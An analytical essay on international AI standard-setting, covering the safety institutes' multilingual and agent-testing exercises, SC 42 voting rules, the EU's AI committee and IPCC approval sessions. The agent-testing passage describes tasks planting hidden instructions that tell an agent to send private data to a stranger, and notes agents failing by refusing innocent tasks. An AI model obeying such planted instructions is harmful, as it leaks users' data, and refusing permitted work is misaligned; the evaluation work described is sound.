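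The human graders were not perfectly reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Farsi and Telugu results each depend on one person. Graders could also see the judge's verdict and the model's name, which may have swayed them towards the judge's verdict and made their disagreement with it look smaller than it was.

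The Cantonese and Farsi tests also left out the injections, which caused the most disagreement in the other languages, so Cantonese's low disagreement figure doesn't show much about how reliable the judge would be in that language. Most results come from one run. The researchers call their findings indicative and put the methods first, which seems right, because the exercise is better evidence of how hard it is to test across languages than of which language is safest.

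### The same request in English and Malay

One English prompt in the exercise was a request to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". Forgery is wrong almost by definition, but people copy handwriting for many reasons, such as practising calligraphy.

Suppose a model refuses the English request and helps with the Malay one. The English item measures whether the model recognises a forgery, while the Malay item measures how it treats an ordinary request. If graders judge the Malay answer by the purpose of the original request, they will mark it unacceptable, and Malay safeguards will look weaker than they are. If they judge it by the Malay wording, they will accept it, but the Malay test will then contain an easy question where the English test has a hard one. A model that refused both requests might get full marks and still be less useful to Malay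 speakers.

Singapore's team suggests that the institutes agree on a list of verbs and nouns with the right connotations before translation starts. That would fix this item, but not one meant to get the model to infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, so the model could not have infringed it.

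The automated judge could also treat equivalent texts differently. It accepted an English ballad about Caleb, who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi ballad about a character with an Afghan name, Perto, who does the same. The judge's reason was that the story "implicitly endorses the use of illegal weapons". The judge also missed some Farsi refusals because it only recognized a refusal at the start of a response. English refusals tend to begin with "I cannot", while Farsi ones often begin with an explanation.

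Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. This brings the prompts closer in meaning but makes their difficulty harder to compare, because each country would be using a partly different test. A shared standard could specify the harm each prompt should test for, let national institutes write the wording, and require them to try the prompts on the same few models first. That would cost more than translation, and the members would still have to agree on what counts as harm.

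The institutes did not always read the existing rules the same way. One model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and added a warning. Canada's grader thought the common guide required a verdict of "acceptable" and objected to that verdict. Elsewhere the report treats a warning followed by harmful help as a typical unacceptable answer. These institutes disagreed even though they worked from one guide and discussed it as they went, so delegates who only exchange written texts would probably disagree more.

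### Testing agents

The multilingual exercise was the Network's second. The institutes published the third, on AI agents, in July 2025. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) again lists every Network member except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the third exercise.

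Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent came across a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which included a password. The agents used simulated software tools, so no real data or money moved.

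Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those for conversation, but they measure more than safety. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, and in the third group it failed if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such breakdowns. Because a clumsy agent and a dangerous one can get the same score, the researchers recommend a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

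English results were better overall, but only because of Model A. The language results are fragile, since a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. Translation had also become harder, because the institutes had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail because of the mismatch.

This time two models acted as judges, and both did worse than the judge in the multilingual exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were generally too lenient, but were stricter than people in Mandarin. Having learned from the earlier exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet, so part of the increase in disagreement may come from more independent human grading. The models and tasks had also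 changed.

Graders also had to decide what counts as harm. One task raised the question of whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. If graders disagree about this, some will fail agents that others consider safe, and better software will not resolve the disagreement. The researchers advise evaluators to agree on such cases before the test.

The United Kingdom led the second part, on cybersecurity. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two other models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to learn which of the tester's choices affect the score. The puzzle set affected it most. In one comparison, the better model solved about 68% of the puzzles in the easier set and 11% in the harder one. Changing the instructions had no significant effect, and making more than five attempts did little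 to reduce the uncertainty.

Findings like these help in writing a standard because they show which test settings it must specify and which it can leave open. They also show how easily a shared test can go wrong. One puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and the researchers attribute four failures in ten attempts to that error. A government that relied on the total score would have underestimated what the model could do.

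The testers in this part used CAISI's version of the harder puzzle set, but CAISI's staff are not among the participants. Although the United States belongs to the Network and supplied this code and much of the written guidance, it did not take part in either exercise. CAISI's small budget or the change of administration might explain its absence, but neither report gives a reason.

### A small club or a large one

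*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), written before the Network's first meeting, considers which countries' institutes should work together. It sets out three models of membership and rates each for speed of response, legitimacy and expertise, based on its writers' judgement rather than measurements.

| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
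|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 summit statement | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

Events have mostly followed the first model. Nine of the eleven signatories are in the Network. The other two, Germany and Italy, are represented only through the EU, and Kenya has joined. In the paper, the purpose of this model was for like-minded countries to agree on safety thresholds, but the Network has published none. The other two tracks also exist, as SC 42 continues its work and the United States and China agreed on a dialogue in September 2026. The hope in the paper was that the safety institutes would keep all three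 tracks consistent, but CAISI, at least, cannot, because other American bodies handle the other two.

The argument for a small group is that a few governments with similar values and strong technical staff can agree quickly and revise their work often. The institutes' record gives this some support. They carried out both exercises within eight months of the founding and finished their first guidance after about 20 months. By comparison, the incident-reporting standard in SC 42 should take roughly 30 months from the OECD's request to publication.

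But the Network may be fast partly because it has avoided subjects that would slow it down. Its guidance is not binding, builds on an American document and leaves the disputed questions open, while the SC 42 draft has to pass formal votes and set definitions that countries may write into law. The Network's ten like-minded members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, so there is little reason to assume they would quickly agree on a threshold at which a developer must stop.

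The objection to the Network is that it leaves out China and most of the world. Counting the EU's 27 states, its ten members cover 35 countries. Kenya is the only one in Africa, and none are in Latin America or South Asia. The 2024 paper warns that China and others might reject standards from such a group as illegitimate. It answers that good work would spread by reputation, and the Network has made that easier by publishing its test sets and using open-source tools. Evaluators anywhere can use them, but those outside the member countries have no representative in the Network to change a definition they dislike.

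The exclusion also deprives the Network of knowledge. Australians graded the Mandarin answers, and Canadians graded the Farsi, Telugu and Cantonese answers. The graders were native speakers or experts, and nothing suggests that they did it badly. But the Cantonese case shows that grading depends on local law as well as language, and an institute in Hong Kong would have applied different law. The 2024 paper treats legitimacy and expertise as separate qualities, rating the small club low on legitimacy and high on expertise, but the two partly overlap in a test that spans languages.

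Membership does not guarantee much influence either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the multilingual exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The label seems a little harsh. Canada did much the same work for three languages, and only Australia and Japan ran their own tests. Kenya also wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the agent exercise and the tools for them. Still, Singapore seems to have had far more say than most members, because it owned the platform and wrote the grading guide.

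On balance, a small club is a sensible place to work out how to test, because members can try a method, find the mistakes and publish them within months. It is much less suited to deciding what level of risk is acceptable, since that decision would affect countries that aren't members. The 2024 paper suggests that the institutes could draft a standard for acceptable risk among themselves and then submit it to SC 42. Chinese, Indian and Brazilian delegates could then try to change it, but the institutes would lose some of the speed of working in a small group.

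## National votes in the ISO/IEC committee on AI

If the testing institutes sent a standard to SC 42, a much larger group of countries would consider it. SC 42 is part of JTC 1, the ISO and IEC committee on information technology, and first met in Beijing in April 2018. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members. By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing members, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), and about a third of the 75 were developing countries. It had published 40 documents by then and had 61 projects under way, including the draft on reporting AI incidents.

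### Members, experts and officers

The joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), whose current edition took effect on 5 October 2026, set out the procedures. Each country has one vote. A participating member must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, while an observing member may attend and comment. Every national body, even one that never joined the committee, may vote on a standard's last two drafts.

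Working groups do most of the writing. SC 42 has five of its own and shares six with other committees, on subjects such as health and finance. Participating members appoint most of the more than 800 experts, who act in a personal capacity. A German engineer in a working group therefore doesn't commit Germany, and the German mirror committee can still vote against a text the engineer helped to write. A convenor leads each group for renewable terms of up to three years and must set aside any national position.

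ANSI runs the secretariat of SC 42 and also represents the United States as a voting member. The secretariat's staff draw up agendas, circulate drafts, collect comments and propose how to handle them. They must act neutrally. The secretariat nominates the chair. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 from the start, and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027.

Outside organisations can take part without a vote. Those with the fullest rights include the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. They can comment, appoint experts and propose new projects, so the OECD could bring its incident framework to the committee. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, has a lower status that lets it join a working group but not propose or lead a project.

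National bodies should settle their positions at home early, because other delegations can't consult their own committees about an objection first raised at a meeting. The directives encourage a country to abstain if its experts cannot agree. Since abstentions do not count, a stalemate between a country's technology companies and its consumer groups could leave that country with no say in the result.

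### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a standard

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them, how staff assess risks and how managers correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities, so a developer could hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model.

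SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019, approved a study of the case for one in April 2020, and in October 2020 approved a project plan and gave the work to Working Group 1, on foundational standards (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, 38 months after the plan was approved and 50 months after the Tokyo meeting. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two years into the drafting. The companion standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025.

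A project that began now would go through these stages:

| Stage | Text | Who decides, and how long they have |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Outline or first draft | Two-thirds of participating members voting, in 8 to 12 weeks |
| Preparation | Working draft | The working group, by consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair, after 8 to 16 weeks of comments |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | All national bodies, in a 12-week vote |
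| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies, in a 6-week vote |

In a committee of SC 42's size, a proposal also needs at least five of the members who voted for it to supply experts, so it can fail even if many countries support it.

At the committee stage, the chair consults the secretariat and judges whether there is consensus. The officers must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection from an important group, but the directives say this is "not akin to a right to veto". If the officers doubt whether there is consensus, they can rely on a two-thirds vote of the participating members. Two members who disagree with the secretariat's plan for a draft can force a discussion of it at a meeting, so even small countries can slow a draft down.

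### A draft that fails with 71% in favour

To pass at the enquiry or approval stage, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count.

Suppose that 30 participating members respond to a draft on testing AI agents, and no other country does. Twenty vote yes, eight vote no and two abstain, which leaves 28 votes. The yes votes are 20/28, or 71%, which meets the first condition. But the no votes are 8/28, or 29%, so the draft fails.

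| Participating members | Other national bodies | Participating votes in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yes, 8 no | None | 71% | 29% | Fails |
| 21 yes, 7 no | None | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| 20 yes, 7 no | None | 74% | 26% | Fails |
| 20 yes, 6 no | None | 77% | 23% | Passes |
| 20 yes, 8 no | 4 yes | 71% | 25% | Passes |
| 18 yes, 10 no | 20 yes | 64% | 21% | Fails |
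| 24 yes, 4 no | 6 no | 86% | 29% | Fails |

When only participating members vote, the limit on opposition is the harder condition to meet, because a draft with 25% against it has 75% in favour. The supporters in the first row need one opponent to switch to yes or two to abstain. They would probably approach the opponents whose objections are easiest to resolve, so a country with a small, specific demand may gain more by voting no than one that rejects the whole text.

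The other national bodies' votes can decide whether a draft passes. Four extra yes votes reduce the opposition from 8 in 28 to 8 in 32, which is just low enough for the draft to pass. Six no votes from these bodies can defeat a draft that 86% of the participating members support. However, a draft that lacks the support of two-thirds of the participating members fails even with 20 extra yes votes.

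If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block a draft. In 2020, when there were 31 participating members, it would have taken eight. The United States and China have one vote each and would need allies to block a draft. The EU's 27 member states each have a standards body, and together these could block a draft, although the directives don't require them to vote the same way.

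A delegate instructed to oppose a text has to find a technical reason, which makes purely political opposition harder but not impossible. Delegates can't vote yes on condition that the wording changes, so those who won't accept the text without a change have to vote no and explain why. After a failed enquiry vote, the chair can put a revised draft to a new vote, return it to the committee stage or turn it into a draft technical specification, a less formal kind of document. The committee can also cancel the project. In the approval vote, members can only accept or reject the text, as in Putnam's model, and comments on an approved draft wait until the next review.

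SC 42 shares some groups with other committees. For standards from these groups, only the participating members of the committee in charge used to count towards approval. According to ISO, a 2026 decision extended this to the participating members of all the committees involved, with one vote per country. Countries on the finance committee could therefore affect the outcome on a joint standard for AI in banking even if they have never joined SC 42.

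### Why equal votes bring unequal influence

SC 42's full meetings draw about 250 people, roughly half of them online, and have recently been held in Berlin, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi. Attending online avoids travel costs, but someone must still pay the attendee's salary, and most of the work takes place between meetings. A national body with two AI specialists can't follow 61 projects closely. If it stops voting, or stops both attending and supplying experts, it can lose its status as a participating member and must then wait a year to regain it. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists "call fatigue" among the committee's problems, so even well-staffed members seem to struggle.

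Kerry attributes large companies' advantage in this work to the staff they can put into long discussions and to their interest in standards that suit their own technology. He thinks most small firms, universities and civil society groups lack the skills or resources to participate actively. Experts are required to act in a personal capacity, but their employers still pay them. An engineer from a cloud company may give honest advice and still know much more about what a requirement would cost the company than about how leaving it out would affect other people.

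Governments can also weaken their own country's influence on standards. After the Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on an export-control list in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could work with it in standards bodies. Kerry reports that the uncertainty deterred Americans from taking part, and that some of it remained after the Biden administration revised the rules.

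Language matters more in these meetings than in most because the product is a text. In an ISO or IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a delegate who misses a change between them may have conceded the point. SC 42 drafts in English, so fluent speakers can propose wording during the meeting, while others may first have to check a translation with colleagues at home. The Malay test of the word "forge" showed that a small difference in meaning can alter what a test measures.

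Controlling the draft probably matters more than any of this. Whoever proposes a project should supply a first draft if possible and must nominate the project leader, who normally leads the discussions of the text. NIST is trying to secure this advantage for the United States with its zero drafts.

### Counting posts and proposals

The list of SC 42 officers for 2025 has 19 posts. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland have one each. Ireland, with about five million people, has four times as many posts as China and leads the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness. A small country can evidently gain considerable influence in SC 42 by supplying people willing to do the work.

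An older list of editors, who revise the drafts, looks similar. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. The United Kingdom supplied them for four, France and Germany for two each, and China, India and Japan for one each. No American was on the list, although Americans held the chair and the secretariat. The list does not support the idea that the largest AI powers write all the texts, though posts are an imperfect measure of influence because officers have to be neutral and some groups matter more than others.

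Across ISO and IEC as a whole, European bodies hold most of the secretariats, according to Kerry. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli offered an explanation in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), which draws on their survey of companies. They argued that because each country is represented in ISO and IEC by one body, the advantage goes to countries where a single, well-organised body gathers companies' views early. Most European countries have such a body, but the United States has many competing standards organisations, so American companies were more likely to hear about a proposal late. Their evidence predates SC 42 and much of China's expansion.

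China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, when it ranked third behind the United Kingdom and Germany (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). It also held 69 ISO secretariats in 2021. A state agency, the Standardization Administration of China, represents the country in both ISO and IEC (Clingendael, *China's rise as a standards power*), so these posts fit into a national strategy more closely than the American ones do.

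However, a country can attend many committees and lead few of them. In November 2021, SESEC's *Participation in ISO* found China in 188 IEC committees and Germany in 189. But China ran 11 IEC secretariats, compared with 36 for Germany, 27 for the United States and 23 for Japan.

The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) is more worrying for Western governments. It calls China the most active participant across the two organisations and reports that China's leadership positions have grown between five- and 17-fold, overtaking those of the major Western powers. Some of the difference may come from the later date and from what each study counts as leadership. Multiples also look dramatic when the starting number is small. Still, every count shows the same trend, and the 2021 figures may understate China's current position.

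Whether China gets its way is harder to establish. Kerry reports that the Carnegie study, which drew on interviews and comments sent to NIST, found that most industry commenters did not believe China was manipulating the standards bodies or breaking their rules. Participants he interviewed himself agreed. They said that Chinese experts often made useful contributions and that weak proposals, some encouraged by government incentives, mostly failed. CSET's *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?* adds that countries and companies can usually ignore a standard they dislike.

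This is evidence of what Western participants think, which is weaker than evidence of what happened to Chinese proposals. Companies that have invested in the present system, or that sell in China, also have reasons not to raise concerns. And a country can gain influence without breaking any rules. Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice* describes how China does this by leading committees, hosting meetings and preparing full technical proposals before others are ready, all of which any participant can do.

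The claim that China dominates these bodies therefore looks overstated, at least for AI. China leads one of SC 42's five main working groups, on computing methods, and has no post in the secretariat. But that group's plan for five or more years ahead includes a "potential AGI related topic". If SC 42 starts a project on AGI, a Chinese convenor could lead the experts who write the first draft.

### The European committee and its missed deadline

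Europe's own committee, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, under the regional standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission accepts such a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. SC 42's voluntary standards carry no such presumption. The two committees share some work, including a joint vote on functional safety, which means preventing dangerous malfunctions.

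In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by 30 April 2025, a deadline JTC 21 missed. The request allowed 23 months, whereas SC 42 took 38 months to develop ISO/IEC 42001. It also came long before legislators agreed on the final text of the Act, so the experts had to start drafting technical rules for a law that was still changing. They also had to cover fundamental rights, a subject in which engineers have no obvious advantage. Delays at SC 42 are mostly an inconvenience, but when JTC 21 is late, companies face a legal duty without an agreed way to meet it.

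The legal effect also makes industry's role more contentious, because companies help write the standards that will be used to show compliance. The Commission responded in its 2022 strategy by keeping non-European companies from voting on the standards it requests. This mainly affected ETSI, where companies vote directly. In CEN and CENELEC, national bodies decide, but Kerry notes that some of the same foreign companies sit on the national committees that do much of the standards work.

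Kerry considers the exclusion a mistake. He argues that large companies have an advantage in every standards body regardless of nationality, and that Europe needs the expertise of foreign developers because its own AI companies lag behind. He would instead bring in more small firms and civil society groups. Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donors to the Centre for European Policy Studies, the partner in his project, but his first point still seems right, since a ban on foreign votes doesn't limit the influence of a large European company. However, adding seats for small firms and civil society groups won't achieve much unless someone funds their participation.

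### Whether the process can keep up with frontier models

The minimum voting periods for the proposal, committee, enquiry and approval stages add up to 34 weeks, or 20 if the chair skips the committee stage and the enquiry draft passes without technical changes. Most of the 38 months for ISO/IEC 42001 must therefore have gone into writing, answering comments and waiting between stages, so shorter ballots would save little of that time.

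ISO and IEC have tightened the timetable. Every project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, though an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months (ISO, 2026). An idea that members are still exploring lapses after 24 months if nobody turns it into a formal proposal. These limits should clear out stalled projects, but a group that cannot win a vote might now be able to delay a draft until it is cancelled.

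Even 36 months is a long time in AI, where developers release new frontier models several times a year. A test that separates safe from unsafe models today may be useless before a committee can publish it. In SC 42's 2025 plan, work on testing systems that continue to learn after release is at least five years away, as is the possible AGI topic. Agreement may also be getting harder. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, calls the world "much more fragmented" and consensus "much more difficult" to reach.

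SC 42's defence is that it concentrates on terms, management methods and frameworks that apply to many uses of AI, and these age more slowly than tests of particular models. For example, ChatGPT appeared while the experts were still drafting ISO/IEC 42001, but the requirements still made sense because an organisation has to assign responsibility and assess risks whatever model it uses. Each subgroup also reviews its plans every year, and recent projects cover generative AI. If a subject moves too fast for a full standard, the committee can publish a working draft early as a technical specification.

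Broad membership is the other part of the defence. World Trade Organization rules give international standards special status that depends partly on openness and consensus, so a faster committee with fewer members would have a weaker claim to it. Kerry argues that slow discussion also filters out unsound proposals, and that standards bodies are generally more agile and better informed than governments. This comparison is fair for legislation but less so for testing, where the Network's institutes have worked faster than SC 42.

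The case for using SC 42 is therefore strong for definitions, reporting formats and management, but weak for limits on specific capabilities. One way around this would be for a standard to fix how to run a test and report the result, while a separate list held the current questions and pass marks. The directives already have a procedure for standards published as databases, which might suit such a list. National delegates would need to agree on who could change the list, and whoever maintained it would have much of the power that the person in charge of the draft has now.

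## National delegates and scientific reports on climate and AI

Delegates need a shared account of what models can do and what harm they might cause before they can agree on how to test a model or when to restrict it. Governments have tried two ways of getting one from scientists. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate advisers, but the chair and the writers control the text.

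The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its scientists review published work and do no new research for it. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and mitigation (ways of limiting emissions), and each group's report runs to more than 1,000 pages. National delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The summary is about 30 pages long and has far more readers than the full report. Negotiators also use it in the UN climate talks, so delegates have a reason to argue over single words.

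### A sentence on the screen

An approval session usually lasts about five days. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the process. Before the session, the authors revise their draft in response to governments' written comments. At the session, staff project the text on a screen, and the scientists responsible for a passage sit beside the chair and explain it. Delegates raise their flags to speak, and the chair presses them for exact wording. The authors then judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying report.

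Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) gives an example from Berlin, where 107 countries sent delegates to approve the summary on mitigation. Saudi Arabia and China wanted to restore earlier wording stressing that the report recommended no particular goals. Switzerland, Tanzania and Norway thought this unnecessary because IPCC reports are not meant to prescribe policy. Co-chair Youba Sokona suggested saying that the report assesses options and their implications for society but recommends none of them. The delegates agreed, which gave Saudi Arabia a disclaimer that covered options instead of goals.

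If nobody can find such a formula, the chair sends the dispute to a smaller group, either a scheduled "contact group" or an informal "huddle", sometimes in a corridor. Delegates ask the authors what a term means and work out what it could imply for the climate talks. Some send home a photograph of the new wording or phone a minister, so Putnam's two levels of negotiation run almost at the same time. The group then takes its text back to the full session, where any delegation can reopen it.

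In Madrid in 1995, scientists wanted to state that humans were influencing the climate. They argued with delegates for two days over whether to call the influence "appreciable" before settling on "discernible", according to an account in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. Hughes reports that the Saudi delegation missed the small-group meeting that produced the text, then objected to it. The delegation withdrew its objection when Saudi Arabia faced being the only country named in a footnote.

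That footnote was possible because the IPCC's rules require governments to make their best efforts to reach consensus and, if they fail, to explain the differing views and record them on request. Formally, then, one country can't block a sentence. But the chair needs a finished text within days, and deleting a disputed passage may be the only way to meet that deadline. SC 42 can settle a dispute with a two-thirds vote, but Hughes doesn't describe a similar option in the IPCC.

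The authors can refuse to add a claim that the full report does not support, but they have less power to prevent deletions, because leaving out a finding rarely contradicts the report.

### How much approval changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received for review with the final texts of eight summaries published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. Several politically sensitive passages grew much more, while others shrank or disappeared.

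| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
| Apparent pause in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| Box on the same subject | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |

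In six of the summaries, the revisions removed between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. They removed 47 per 100 in the 2007 summary on impacts and 33 per 100 in the 2014 summary on mitigation, both of which came out of unusually tense sessions.

Mach and colleagues then classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts, assigning each up to two purposes from a list of 11. Of these revisions, 598 came before the session, after the summary's authors had read the written comments, and 288 came during it. Clarity and scientific rigour fell from 38% of the purposes before the session to 23% during it, while policy relevance and fuller coverage of examples rose from 14% to 30%. For this summary at least, a government that sent no written comments missed the stage when most of the changes were made.

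The word counts are easy to check, but the purposes depend on the judgement of researchers who knew the process from the inside. They chose this summary because they knew it best. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that produced it, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*.

Adding words can also weaken a text. At the 2022 session on mitigation, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to statements about cutting emissions, according to Hughes. The word generally limits these statements to fossil fuels burned without capturing the carbon dioxide. Adding it narrows the finding, but a word count would show only that the text had grown.

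### The income groups of 2014

The biggest deletion in these summaries came in Berlin. The draft on mitigation sorted countries into four groups by income and compared their emissions. Rich countries still emitted the most per person, but developing countries accounted for most of the recent growth, as National Geographic (2014) reported. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Older climate treaties had put the duty to cut emissions first on developed countries, and grouping countries by income could have helped to justify new duties.

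David Victor, one of the authors, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that objected. Their side had substantive arguments. Third World Resurgence, a magazine sympathetic to them, reports that developing countries considered the method scientifically flawed and feared that splitting them by income would hurt them in the climate talks. In written comments that Hughes collected, some governments asked for more on historical emissions, while others, apparently developed countries, wanted more on present and future emissions. A chart of recent growth by income group, even an accurate one, would have suited the second group.

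A contact group met over three days and failed to agree, so the figures and related paragraphs were removed. Mach and colleagues count three deleted figures and ten panels deleted from other figures, while Hughes counts four deleted figures. Saudi Arabia still stated its reservations about income-based groupings in the full report, according to the IPCC's record of the session.

The authors disagreed about how much damage this did. Victor complained that a "strikingly large amount of scientific material" had gone. In Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, Yacob Mulugetta, who coordinated the chapter on energy, called the result "fairly balanced". Delegates had removed the findings from the text that ministers read and governments approved, but the income groups remained in the full report and its technical summary, and some of the authors published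 the deleted figures in the journal *Science*.

A similar fight had ended differently seven months earlier. In September 2013 the summary on physical science included the finding that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, which implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea spread, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and it was reportedly the last part that delegates approved. Delegates kept the finding, and the passage nearly doubled in length, as the table shows. The chapter's authors had heard about the objections in advance and had written with them in mind.

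Three of the four countries that Victor named failed to remove one finding but succeeded in removing another. Preparation may explain part of the difference. The content of the findings probably mattered too, because a carbon budget limits the world's total emissions without dividing them among countries, whereas the income groups pointed to particular countries. How a session is chaired can also matter, since one session approved a box on the climate convention's objective and another deleted a box on the same subject.

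### Who sends delegates and who speaks

Every member government can object to a sentence, but many send only one delegate. Hughes looked at the sessions that approved the synthesis reports, which combine the work of the three working groups, and found that 104 of the 177 countries that had attended at least one were represented by a single delegate. One person can't follow two contact groups at once or stay alert through the all-night meetings near the end. About 30 governments do most of the talking. In the three working-group sessions of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

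Delegation size alone does not explain how much a country speaks. Japan sends the largest delegations to the synthesis sessions, with 15 people on average, but in 2021 and 2022 it spoke far less than India, which averages about three delegates. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions, twice China's share. Three of the four delegates whom Saint Kitts and Nevis sent to the latest synthesis session came from Climate Analytics, a policy institute, so a small state can bring in expertise it lacks.

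The pandemic allowed a rough test of whether cheaper attendance helps. The three sessions of 2021 and 2022 took place online, while the synthesis session met in person, as it had in the previous round. In *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024) used the synthesis sessions to account for growing interest in climate change, and estimated that meeting online added about 1.5 delegates to the average delegation. Larger delegations generally spoke more, but not those from countries in time zones far from Europe's. In one session, only 8 of the 106 negotiating hours fell within the working day in Vanuatu, which registered a sizable delegation whose members said little.

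These counts come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which does not record every intervention, and they don't show who got the wording they wanted. Hughes thinks experience matters more than the number of interventions. David Warrilow, who attended for Britain from 1995 to 2016, often chaired contact groups and brokered compromises because other delegates trusted his grasp of the science and the procedure.

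Governments may also benefit from having scientists among the authors. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third of the drafters of the summaries in the last two rounds. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined government comments on the 2022 mitigation summary and found that authors were more likely to accept comments from the country where they worked. Authors employed by governments showed no such tendency, so Crippa and Bayer suspect career incentives more than official pressure. However, the finding is a correlation, and when they varied the nationality of the commenting government in an experiment with IPCC authors, it made no difference. They argue that the experiment left out conditions that make favouritism easy, such as deciding as a team, but a sceptic could fairly count the result against them.

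### The AI report and its panel

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain mandated the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The British testing institute UK AISI and the Quebec research institute Mila provide the secretariat.

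According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists commented on its early drafts. An expert panel of government nominees then reviewed the combined draft, as did senior scientists, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers, who had full discretion over the content, used comments "where appropriate". Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report. Nominees could try to persuade the writers to change a sentence but had no session in which they could delay it.

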